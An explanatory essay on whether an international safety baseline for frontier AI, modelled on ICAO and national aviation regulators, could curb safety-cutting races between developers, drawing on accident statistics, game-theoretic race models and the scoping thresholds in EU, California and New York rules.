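# International safety baselines for high-risk AI development, modelled on aviation safety standards

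## How aviation safety is governed and why it is proposed as a model for AI

An international safety baseline for AI would be a set of minimum technical and regulatory requirements that every participating state applies to its own AI developers, though any state could set stricter ones. No such baseline exists yet. People who want one often point to civil aviation, where almost every country accepts the same minimum rules and fatal accidents have become very rare.

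Their proposals concern a small class of AI systems called frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. A model can therefore be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next. High-risk development is the training, testing or release of a frontier model whose abilities could help cause harm on a very large scale. Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), lists four areas of concern: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that such rules would bind.

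### From treaty to airline

The aviation system rests on the Chicago Convention, a treaty that 52 states signed in December 1944 and that now has 193 parties. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) traces its origins to a commission set up in 1919 under an earlier treaty, the Paris Convention. Under the Chicago Convention, each state has full sovereignty over the air above its territory, and no airline may run a scheduled service into a country without that country's permission. The permission requirement is important for safety because a state can refuse.

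The treaty also founded the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency in Montreal. Its 36-state Council adopts the common technical rules, called Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs), by a two-thirds vote. The SARPs fill nineteen annexes on matters such as pilot licences, airworthiness, dangerous goods and accident investigation. A standard binds a state unless the state notifies ICAO that it will deviate. States should try to follow recommended practices.

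ICAO cannot enforce its standards. Enforcement falls to the member states, acting alone or by agreement with one another, as David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz explain in their chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection on what AI policy could learn from older institutions. When the Boeing 737 MAX turned out to have a safety problem, grounding it was up to individual states.

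National authorities do most of the regulating. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does much of this work for the EU. These authorities write the international Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs) into domestic law, add far more detailed rules of their own, and check designs, factories, airlines and crews for compliance. Manufacturers and airlines do most of the safety work itself, including stress tests, maintenance and pilot training.

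### One airliner, from drawing board to landing

Suppose Boeing designs a new airliner in the United States, and a German airline buys one to fly from Frankfurt to Tokyo.

Boeing first needs a type certificate, which is the FAA's finding that the design meets the airworthiness rules. The certificate covers the design and not any single aircraft. EASA must also approve the design before a European airline can use it, but it can rely on much of the FAA's work instead of repeating it, a practice generally called mutual recognition. In their aviation safety agreement, the United States and the EU declare their rules "sufficiently compatible to permit reciprocal acceptance of approvals and findings of compliance".

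When the airline takes delivery, Germany registers the aircraft and issues an individual certificate of airworthiness for it. German authorities also license the pilots and approve the airline as an operator.

Japan has examined none of this, but Article 33 of the Chicago Convention requires it to recognise the German certificates and licences if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as the ICAO minimum. Japan has separately agreed to let the airline fly the route, a right that states mostly exchange in bilateral deals with little involvement from ICAO. The crew carries the certificates on board, and Japanese officials may check them after landing. If the aircraft ran off the runway at Tokyo, Japan would be responsible for the investigation.

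Japan lets a German airline's aircraft in because it trusts Germany to apply the minimum standards, and it could keep the airline out if it lost that trust. The FAA routinely rates other countries on whether they meet ICAO standards, and the EU keeps a list of banned airlines. Much of the incentive to meet the minimum comes from the risk of losing access to foreign markets, and ICAO has no comparable penalty of its own.

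### The accident record

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts commercial jets into four generations and gives a ten-year average of fatal accidents for each. The figures here are the last in each series. The series for the first generation stops around 1981, when few of the early jets were still flying.

| Jet generation | In service from | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights |
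|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | 2.45 |
| Second | 1964 | Better autopilot and automatic throttle | 1.11 |
| Third | 1980 | Electronic displays, terrain warning | 0.14 |
| Fourth | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls | 0.04 |

The rate falls about sixtyfold from top to bottom. Airbus puts the 2025 rate for all jets together at 0.09, but this excludes the June 2025 crash of Air India flight 171, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Including it would raise the year's fatal accidents from three to four and the rate to about 0.11.

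The airlines' trade association, IATA, uses a broader count that includes turboprops and the Air India 171 crash. It recorded 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, of which eight were fatal, killing 394 people on board (IATA, 2026). From 2021 to 2025 there was an average of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, compared with one per 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016. The recent rate is 0.18 per million flights, so even on this broader count it is about a fourteenth of the rate for the first jets, although this ratio is only a rough guide because the fleets differ.

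Other measures show a similar improvement. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 645 fatal accidents since 1959, only 31 of them in the last ten years. Early types that no longer fly commercially had 3.04 accidents per million departures that both killed someone and destroyed the aircraft, compared with 0.52 for all types over the whole period. MIT research reported by MIT News found that a passenger's risk of dying fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Fatal accidents are now so rare that a single year's count is a poor guide to the trend. IATA (2026) counted one in 2023 and seven in 2024.

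It is hard to say how much of this is due to the rules. Airbus credits regulation, training, safety culture and above all technology, for which it gives figures. The rate of crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground fell 87% between the second generation of aircraft and the third, which introduced navigation displays and terrain warnings. The rate of crashes after loss of control in flight fell 91% between the third generation and the fourth, in which computers began to stop pilots from pushing an aircraft past its limits. Airbus has an interest in crediting technology, since its aircraft made 79% of all fourth-generation flights in 2025. Newer aircraft may also tend to fly for richer airlines and into better airports, which would make the technology look more effective than it is. Airlines also began training crews to work together in the cockpit in the 1970s, and this became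 standard practice in the 1980s. Radar coverage and more reliable engines contributed too.

The effects of the rules and the technology are also hard to separate. ICAO has standards for collision-avoidance systems and flight data recorders, and a common standard probably puts such devices on aircraft whose owners would not otherwise have paid for them. ICAO is also older than the passenger jet, so even the worst years of the jet age fell under the Chicago Convention, and there is no earlier period of jet travel to compare them with.

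The same rules can go with very different safety results. From 2021 to 2025, African airlines had 9.37 accidents of all kinds per million flights and North Asian airlines had 0.18, a roughly fiftyfold difference, although the same SARPs apply to both regions. The regions differ in their fleets, their airports and the capacity of their national authorities. The gap is a reason to doubt that a common minimum for AI would by itself make AI equally safe everywhere.

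### Why anyone would cut safety work

Suppose two AI companies each have a new model nearly ready, and proper testing would take two months. Whoever releases first gets the customers, the press and perhaps the next round of investment. Neither loses ground if both test, but a company that tests alone falls behind, and the public still gets an untested model from its rival. Each therefore has a reason to cut its tests short, even if both would prefer that both test fully. This is safety-cutting competition, in which rivals reduce safety work because the time or money it takes would let another get ahead. It can happen even when no company is reckless or indifferent to the danger.

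States face a version of the same problem when they decide how strictly to regulate. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warned that the geopolitical benefits of AI may make states unwilling to regulate it adequately, and noted that opponents of regulation were already citing national competitiveness. A state that regulates its developers lightly keeps most of the economic and military gain, while an accident or a cyberattack may harm people in any country. Some of those involved also see the stakes as enormous. Amodei compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. A government that believes anything close to this will be reluctant to accept a two-month delay.

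A baseline is supposed to change the incentives for developers and regulators. If every serious rival has to run the same tests, a developer can no longer gain a lead by skipping them, and a regulator can require them without putting the developers it oversees at a disadvantage.

### How the comparison reached AI

Academics were the first to propose aviation as a model for AI governance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists work from 2020 onwards that borrows from ICAO, usually alongside other bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency and the UN's climate panel. The 2023 paper by Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, proposed an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set international standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. It gave ICAO as one of three precedents. Another 2023 proposal was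 for an International AI Organization that would certify states' regulation rather than companies. Microsoft published its 2024 collection with a caution that which institution makes the best analogy matters less than which of the institutions' functions AI needs.

In 2026 the heads of leading AI companies also called for regulation, and one of them, Anthropic's Amodei, used aviation as a model. OpenAI published a plan for governing frontier AI, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found much more specific about overriding other rules than about how to measure risk, where to set thresholds or who would assess it. Eight days after OpenAI's plan, Anthropic published its own framework together with Amodei's June essay, which calls for an FAA-style regulator that could block a model's release. Constantin's *AI’s biggest rivals converge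 on AI regulation* (2026) reported that by July Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all wanted independent testing before release and a single body to set standards. In September, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman and Amodei also agreed that AI development needed to slow down. According to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), Amodei set out five principles for legislation on 30 November, with Democrats due to take control of both houses of Congress in January.

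The 2023 papers used ICAO, the international body, as their model, while Amodei has since turned to the FAA, the US national regulator. Altman and Hassabis also want the United States in charge, though Constantin reports that the three disagree on how much power Washington should hold. An American FAA for AI could bind American companies and perhaps foreign ones that sell in the United States, but it would not by itself give China any reason to restrain its own developers. Amodei does want compatible standards across borders, but he would start with a coalition of democracies rather than a treaty with 193 parties, like ICAO's. Coalition members would share advanced chips and deny them to adversaries, and other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards.

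*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) treats ICAO and its maritime counterpart as successful models but concludes that AI governance cannot simply replicate existing institutions.

### What a regime for AI would have to settle

The most basic question is whether a common minimum safety standard would reduce the pressure on developers to cut safety in order to compete, since most of the case for a standard depends on this. If it would, somebody has to decide which models, developers and activities the standard covers, how safe a model must be, and what evidence would show this. In aviation, the main check happens before an aircraft carries passengers. It is still undecided who would check an AI model before release and who could stop the release.

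International rules also raise the questions of who would write them and whether they could be updated fast enough for a technology that changes within months. How would other states find out that one of them was not applying the rules, and what could they withhold from it, given that a model reaches foreign users over the internet and, unlike an aircraft, does not need permission to land? When something goes wrong, who reports it, and who investigates if the developer is in one country and the victims are in another? Governments would have to agree on all of this, so the hardest questions may be the political ones of why rival states, above all the United States and China, resist common rules, and whether a treaty, a club of allies or a narrow agreement between the two is most likely to produce them.

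## Whether a common minimum would reduce safety-cutting competition

Economists and political scientists have modelled races between AI developers since at least 2013. Most of their models support the claim that a common minimum would reduce the pressure to cut safety work, but only under conditions that some current plans for AI do not meet. There is less evidence from real industries, and it is more mixed.

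### A race between two developers

This example uses made-up payoffs. Two developers are each close to finishing a powerful model. A cautious developer does all its safety work, and a hasty one skips some of it. If both are cautious, each gets 50. If only one is hasty, it gets 56 because it takes most of the market, and its rival gets 12. If both are hasty, neither gains a lead, a serious accident becomes more likely, and each gets 30.

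Each developer does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. It gets 56 instead of 50 against a cautious rival, and 30 instead of 12 against a hasty one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers hurry and get 30 each, when each could have had 50 if both had been cautious.

Suppose a regulator punishes haste. The developer cares about the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the size of the sanction.

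| What the two developers do | No penalty | Expected penalty of 10 | Expected penalty of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 50 each | 50 each | 50 each |
| One hasty, one cautious | 56 and 12 | 46 and 12 | 36 and 12 |
| Both hasty | 30 each | 20 each | 10 each |

With a penalty of 10, a developer does better to be cautious if its rival is cautious (50 against 46), but hasty if its rival is hasty (20 against 12). Each developer therefore has to guess what the other will do, and on these numbers it should be cautious only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be cautious too. A penalty below 6 changes nothing, because haste is still the better choice whatever the rival does. Once the penalty exceeds 18, as it would at 20, caution is always better.

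The sanction needed to deter haste depends on the chance of detection. If the regulator catches one case of haste in four, a sanction of 80 produces an expected penalty of 20. If it catches one in twenty, the sanction has to be 400 to produce the same expected penalty, which is eight times what a developer earns from a safe race. Few regulators could collect that much. Wagman (2026) makes the same point about states in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, arguing that perfect verification is impossible, so the aim should be to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the rational choice.

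The rule works much less well if one of the two developers is in a country that has not joined. That developer faces no penalty, so it hurries. With an expected penalty of 20, the regulated developer stays cautious and gets 12 instead of the 30 it would get without the rule, so it will probably lobby hard for repeal. With an expected penalty of 10, it breaks the rule, since haste still earns it 20. Penalizing the outsider, for example by excluding it from members' markets, could fix this. The penalty would only have to exceed 6, provided the regulated developer stayed cautious. But someone would have to impose it across a border, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that races to the bottom are much harder to control through regulation outside the sovereign state.

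*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay, disputes that the race has this structure. Whether it does depends on the payoff of 56. If a hasty winner's own accident would probably ruin it, winning that way may be worth less than 50. Developers would then start out roughly where the penalty of 10 puts them, willing to be cautious if they expect the same of each other. A baseline would mainly have to give them grounds for expecting it.

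### What makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of safety-cutting competition. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with a payoff of 0. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 another team's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

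The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing its choice alone. If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en) or 1, whichever is lower. With µ = 1 and maximum enmity, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity lowers these risks to zero and 60%.

Armstrong and colleagues do not model a legal minimum, but one can be added to their model. If the two teams with a 50% risk must both have a safety level of at least 0.9, the risk falls to 10%. Each team still has an even chance of winning, because both have slowed down by the same amount, and each one's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.45. Without the minimum, each team was giving up safety for an advantage that the other's cuts cancelled out. This simple argument for a baseline assumes that both teams obey it.

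Later models add complications that matter for the design of a baseline. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, and calls a race "decisive" when a small lead makes victory much more likely. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to improve the chance of winning. The paper also relaxes the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's safety matters too, states generally put less into safety, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit. This seems closer to AI, where a developer in second place also trains and releases powerful models.

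A competitor that is slightly behind may be the most dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the trailing state is not very capable, or does not much fear the other's victory, it waits unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the gap is modest, it deploys early despite the risk, and the shared risk falls once it catches up.

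Experiments with people suggest the same thing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives the rules of one such race, taken from earlier work by Domingos and Han. A safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. Each unsafe choice adds to the chance that the company loses everything at the end. The participants played for small stakes, and a board of directors may behave differently. Still, the experiment suggests that players rush partly because of their position in the race, and not only because of their taste for risk.

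Stafford and colleagues also found that safer technology can make a race riskier, an effect called risk compensation. If researchers make the most powerful version of a technology somewhat safer, a state that would have settled for a weaker version may now deploy the powerful one. A baseline that only listed precautions would be vulnerable to this, since a developer could take every precaution and then feel safe enough to attempt something more dangerous. Limiting the risk that remains after the precautions would leave less room for this.

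### When a rule can do harm

A common minimum has drawbacks, and in some models they outweigh the benefits. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models development as a race over many rounds for one large prize. Developers who skip safety work move s times as fast as those who do it, but lose everything with probability p. Over time, developers copy whoever is doing better.

For a short race, the results fall into three zones:

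| Risk of disaster from skipping safety | When haste is 1.5 times as fast | What developers do | What is best for them as a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − 1/s | Below 33% | Skip safety | Skip safety |
| Between the two limits | 33% to 78% | Skip safety | Do the safety work |
| Above 1 − 1/(3s) | Above 78% | Do the safety work | Do the safety work |

Regulation is needed only in the middle zone of risk. At higher risk developers are careful anyway, and at lower risk a safety rule delays a benefit that was worth the risk. Two developers who rush collect the prize 1.5 times as fast but keep it with probability 1 − p, so together they are better off rushing if 1.5 × (1 − p) is more than 1. The lower limit of the zone is therefore p = 1/3.

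The model measures welfare by the developers' average payoff, so it does not show that a 30% chance of disaster calls for no regulation. The zones stay the same when the racers share the damage from a disaster, but the calculation leaves out a public that has no stake in the prize and may suffer most of the harm. Counting that harm would reduce the lower limit, possibly by a lot. The model still supports a more modest warning that a baseline should leave low-risk development alone, and that regulators may not know early on which development is low-risk.

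The same group later proposed a way around this ignorance in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021). Developers choose whether to make a mutual promise of safety, and only those who promise and then cheat are punished. Developers who never promise can take risks freely, but others know what they are doing and can respond in kind. In the model, this produces more safety in the middle zone than punishment alone does, without suppressing useful risk-taking where the danger is low. The scheme is weakest against developers who would rather race than promise, and there may be several of them in frontier AI.

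An earlier model of one AI provider and one customer firm found that weak safety rules could backfire. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) adds competition and bargaining further down the supply chain and does not find this effect, so the effect may have come from the earlier model's simpler set-up. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out in *AI Safety and Competition* that the advantage of being first can cause premature deployment, but that a firm may also wait too long in order to learn from a rival's mistakes. A common minimum would not help with such delays.

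### Safety spending and speed

An important design choice is whether the minimum covers only how much safety work developers do, or also how fast they move. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that divide their computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Each lab gains by arriving first and considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates for everyone.

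In Gan's central scenario, the three racing labs put half their computing power into capability research and 5% into safety. They take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe along the way is 75%. Gan compares this with a common rule that sets one research share for all three labs to maximise their joint payoff. Under that rule, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1%.

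Gan also tests a rule closer to an ordinary safety requirement, under which every lab must put 25% of its computing power into safety, five times as much as before, but may go as fast as it likes with the rest. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%, because safety knowledge takes time to build up and the labs still have the same reason to hurry. Restraint by a single lab also achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

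These are scenario figures, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the results change when Gan varies them. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, the model cannot reproduce labs choosing to spend half their computing power on research at any strength of competition. Even so, the gap between 53.6% and 4.1% is wide enough to make a baseline that only prescribes safety spending look like a poor choice. The AI Futures Project's example also includes a regime closer to certification, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The risk under that regime is about 40%, but this figure is the forecasters' own judgment, which Gan takes as an input.

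Aviation rules limit how fast manufacturers can move in one sense, since no airliner carries passengers before the authority has approved its design, however far ahead its maker is. A test that every developer had to pass before releasing a model would work similarly. It would miss some of the danger that Gan describes, because part of it arises while a lab is still training a stronger model.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask whether firms might slow down without any rule. In their model, two firms choose their speed from moment to moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both face a risk of disaster that grows with the gap. The firms race if the risk is low but pace themselves if it is high, since each stands to lose its future profits. At intermediate levels either outcome can sustain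 itself, much as in the worked game with a penalty of 10. A baseline with fairly weak penalties might do the most good here, by leading both firms to expect the slower pace. The model judges risk by the threat to the firms' profits, so the public could still refuse a risk that two companies would rationally run.

The models differ on whether developers should know how far their rivals have got. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was always safest. With two teams, µ = 1 and maximum enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 67% once each team knows its own capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of everyone's capability is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. States compete less hard when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of secrecy with the missile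 race of the 1950s. The United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and built quickly. By the time it learned otherwise in 1961, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four.

Fudenberg and Koh favour openness. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more reason to break an understanding. The disagreement with the two older models probably comes from how they treat time. In those models, each competitor chooses its safety level once, so information can only affect how much risk it accepts. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can see a rival speed up and respond. A baseline that required developers to report the abilities of unreleased models would therefore be safer if it also gave someone the power to act on the reports.

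The number of competitors also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. In the model, more firms mean more speed and less safety. Above a certain market size, firms keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so the firm may as well race and hope to win.

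Because a rule that binds everyone could leave each company better off, it is easier to believe companies that race and ask for regulation at the same time. A demanding baseline would probably push small developers out of the frontier, and in this model fewer competitors means less risk. It would also mean larger profits for the remaining companies, which critics suspect is why they want regulation.

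### Airlines under financial pressure

Aviation offers some evidence on how competition affects safety when a minimum is already in force. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the finances of 35 large scheduled passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their accidents and less serious incidents. Less profitable airlines had more of both, and the link was stronger among smaller carriers. Industry-wide accident rates showed no such link with profits, so the pattern seems to reflect financial trouble at particular airlines rather than bad years for the whole industry.

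Madsen's later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, as described by Brigham Young University (BYU), complicates this. It compared each airline's results with its own profit goal and found that airlines were safest when they did much better or much worse than the goal. For every 10% by which results differed from the goal, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. A manager who is just short of a target may be tempted to cut safety spending, perhaps without quite noticing, while one who has missed it by a lot has less to gain. Neither study is an experiment, and an airline's finances can be linked to old aircraft, difficult routes or poor management. But both suggest that finances can affect safety even among airlines that fly under the same rules. A minimum limits how far a company can cut, but most airlines operate above it and so still have room to cut.

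Airline deregulation is a more direct test of how competition affects safety. In 1978 Congress began to let US airlines set their own fares and choose routes, but it left the FAA's safety rules in place. The accident rate kept falling, even though competition became much fiercer and many people expected safety to suffer. This is consistent with a fixed minimum preventing airlines from competing by cutting safety, although aircraft and navigation were improving in the same years and could have hidden a modest harm.

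In *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), Will Hunt looked for a race to the bottom in aviation's use of AI and found little sign of one. The industry was adopting AI slowly in safety-critical systems. The Boeing 737 MAX is a counterexample from outside AI. Although airworthiness rules applied throughout, Boeing developed the plane under competitive pressure from the Airbus A320neo, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

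Airlines may also behave well for reasons that have little to do with a common minimum. A crash is public, the victims are the airline's own customers, and the airline pays for it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a similar argument about drug companies, which compete fiercely on speed but rarely race to the bottom on safety. They need approval before they can sell, and doctors, patients and insurers all prefer drugs with a proven record. AI developers mostly did not face such pressures in 2025. Few applications needed approval, liability was unclear, and customers could not easily judge how safe a model was. A baseline for AI would therefore have to discourage safety-cutting with less help from other pressures than aviation's baseline ever had.

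### AI developers under pressure

The best evidence that AI developers respond to each other's safety choices is that some have said so in their own policies. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. The clause allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. A developer facing a penalty of 10 in the worked game follows the same policy, staying cautious as long as the other developer does.

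Anthropic moved in a similar direction. Its 2023 policy committed it to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, and *Time* reported that the company saw little use in stopping alone while competitors continued. Gan's model partly supports this reasoning, though a company that did not want to stop would likely offer the same reasoning.

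Testing time has also been under pressure. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That may well be true, and shorter testing is not always worse. But outsiders have no good way to tell, including rivals deciding how long to test their own models.

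Companies do sometimes choose caution even when it puts them at a commercial disadvantage. OpenAI spent about six months on the safety of GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Anthropic had an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the lead in a market that Anthropic might have opened. The race began anyway, and Anthropic's experience shows that a cautious developer can expect to lose ground to competitors.

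In September 2026, Amodei and Altman both backed "pacing the frontier", which meant slowing capability work so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis and Elon Musk also supported it, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for it. Wagman thought it fair to ask whether companies leading a race have competitive reasons to want it slower, but found the suspicion harder to hold after that month's events, which included a safety researcher's resignation from Anthropic.

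The agreement that followed was much weaker. On 29 September six American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Gan, the accord provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties and no limit on speed. Audits might still make cheating easier to detect, and a signatory caught cheating would face some embarrassment. In the worked game, this amounts to an expected penalty of perhaps 1 or 2, but the penalty must exceed 6 to have any effect.

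### What a minimum would need

A common baseline would reduce safety-cutting competition only if developers lost more than they gained by rushing. The gain from rushing grows as the prize grows and as small leads become more valuable, so a penalty that is sufficient one year could be too small two years later. A sanction that scales with the advantage, such as keeping the non-compliant model off the market, would stay effective longer than a fine. If the penalty cannot be made large enough to deter rushing by itself, developers also need good evidence that their rivals are complying, which will be hard to get between hostile states.

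The requirement also has to apply to what developers are competing over. If they compete on release dates, a common test before release removes the advantage of skipping it. But a release test would not affect most of the competition if developers are mainly racing to be first to use AI to speed up their own AI research. The rules would then have to cover training and internal use, where they would be more intrusive and much harder to check.

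A common minimum does not need every developer to take part. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a competitor that is far behind has little to gain from cutting corners, and the leader has little to fear from it. The danger comes from a hostile outsider close enough to win by cutting corners. Such a competitor may agree to hold back if it gets something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) found that a state that is behind will sometimes give up one kind of technology if the leader shares other discoveries, and that such a pact can enforce itself. A baseline could leave out hundreds of small developers with little harm to its purpose, but a single Chinese or American company near the frontier could undo most of its benefit by staying out.

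## Deciding which models, developers and activities are covered

A baseline needs a rule that picks out the few developers near the frontier without holding up a lot of harmless work elsewhere. Aviation mostly avoids this problem by sorting aircraft by type and use. ICAO's annex on flight operations, for example, has separate parts for commercial aeroplanes, private aeroplanes and helicopters, which inspectors can usually tell apart easily. A general-purpose AI model does not fit such categories, because the same model can draft letters, write software and, if its safeguards fail, help someone plan a biological attack.

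### Compute, money, capability and use

Most rules for frontier AI start from training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The EU's AI Act puts a general-purpose model in its "systemic risk" class if training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to a review of thresholds in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it is just as capable.

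California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, shows that the count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Every developer above the threshold must publish basic facts about a new model and report serious incidents. Only "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in gross revenue the year before, must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The amended version of New York's RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same two figures and takes effect in January 2027.

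Anthropic's framework (June 2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP (the EU's compute threshold) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Rules can also depend on how people use AI, as aviation rules depend on how people use aircraft. The EU combines both approaches in its AI Act, which regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). In 2026 the EU postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. It delayed those for AI inside medical devices, machinery and toys until August 2028, but the National Law Review reports that the rules for the largest general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

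### Three invented developers

Suppose three developers have each finished a model that could give a beginner serious help with a biological weapon. The first is a large laboratory. The second is a small one that reached the same ability cheaply by using better algorithms and training partly on outputs from the large laboratory's model. The third releases its model with open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that make up the model and run or alter it.

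| | Large laboratory | Small laboratory | Open-weight publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^26 |
| AI revenue per year | $20 billion | $40 million | $200 million |
| AI research spending per year | $15 billion | $150 million | $700 million |
| **Rule** | | | |
| EU AI Act | Covered | Escapes unless designated | Covered |
| California and New York | All duties | Escapes | Basic duties only |
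| Anthropic's framework | Covered | Escapes | Escapes |
| A limit of 10^24 FLOP | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A reliable capability test | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Rules for high-risk uses | Only for those uses | Only for those uses | Only for those uses |

The publisher falls outside Anthropic's framework and most of California's duties because giving a model away brings in little revenue. Yet its model took twice the compute of California's threshold for a frontier model, and anyone can have a copy. If a retailer with $50 billion in sales owned the publisher, California would count the retailer's revenue too and impose the full duties, whereas Anthropic's revenue test counts only income from AI.

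Lawmakers include financial tests to spare small companies, and revenue is easy to audit. But the California rule uses the previous year's revenue, and a revenue test would miss a new laboratory that has billions from investors but no product. Anthropic's alternative test, based on research spending, would cover that laboratory if it spent enough.

A small laboratory escapes almost all of these requirements, a gap that New York's original RAISE Act partly addressed. Its definition of a frontier model, on the New York State Senate website, included any model that a developer made by distilling a frontier model, which means training on the stronger model's outputs. A small laboratory might still have avoided the main duties, which applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal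 Preemption Debate* (2025). The 2026 amendment dropped the distillation clause and, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. Matching California made life simpler for developers that operate in both states but reduced the law's coverage, and governments negotiating an international baseline would also be tempted to give up coverage for consistency.

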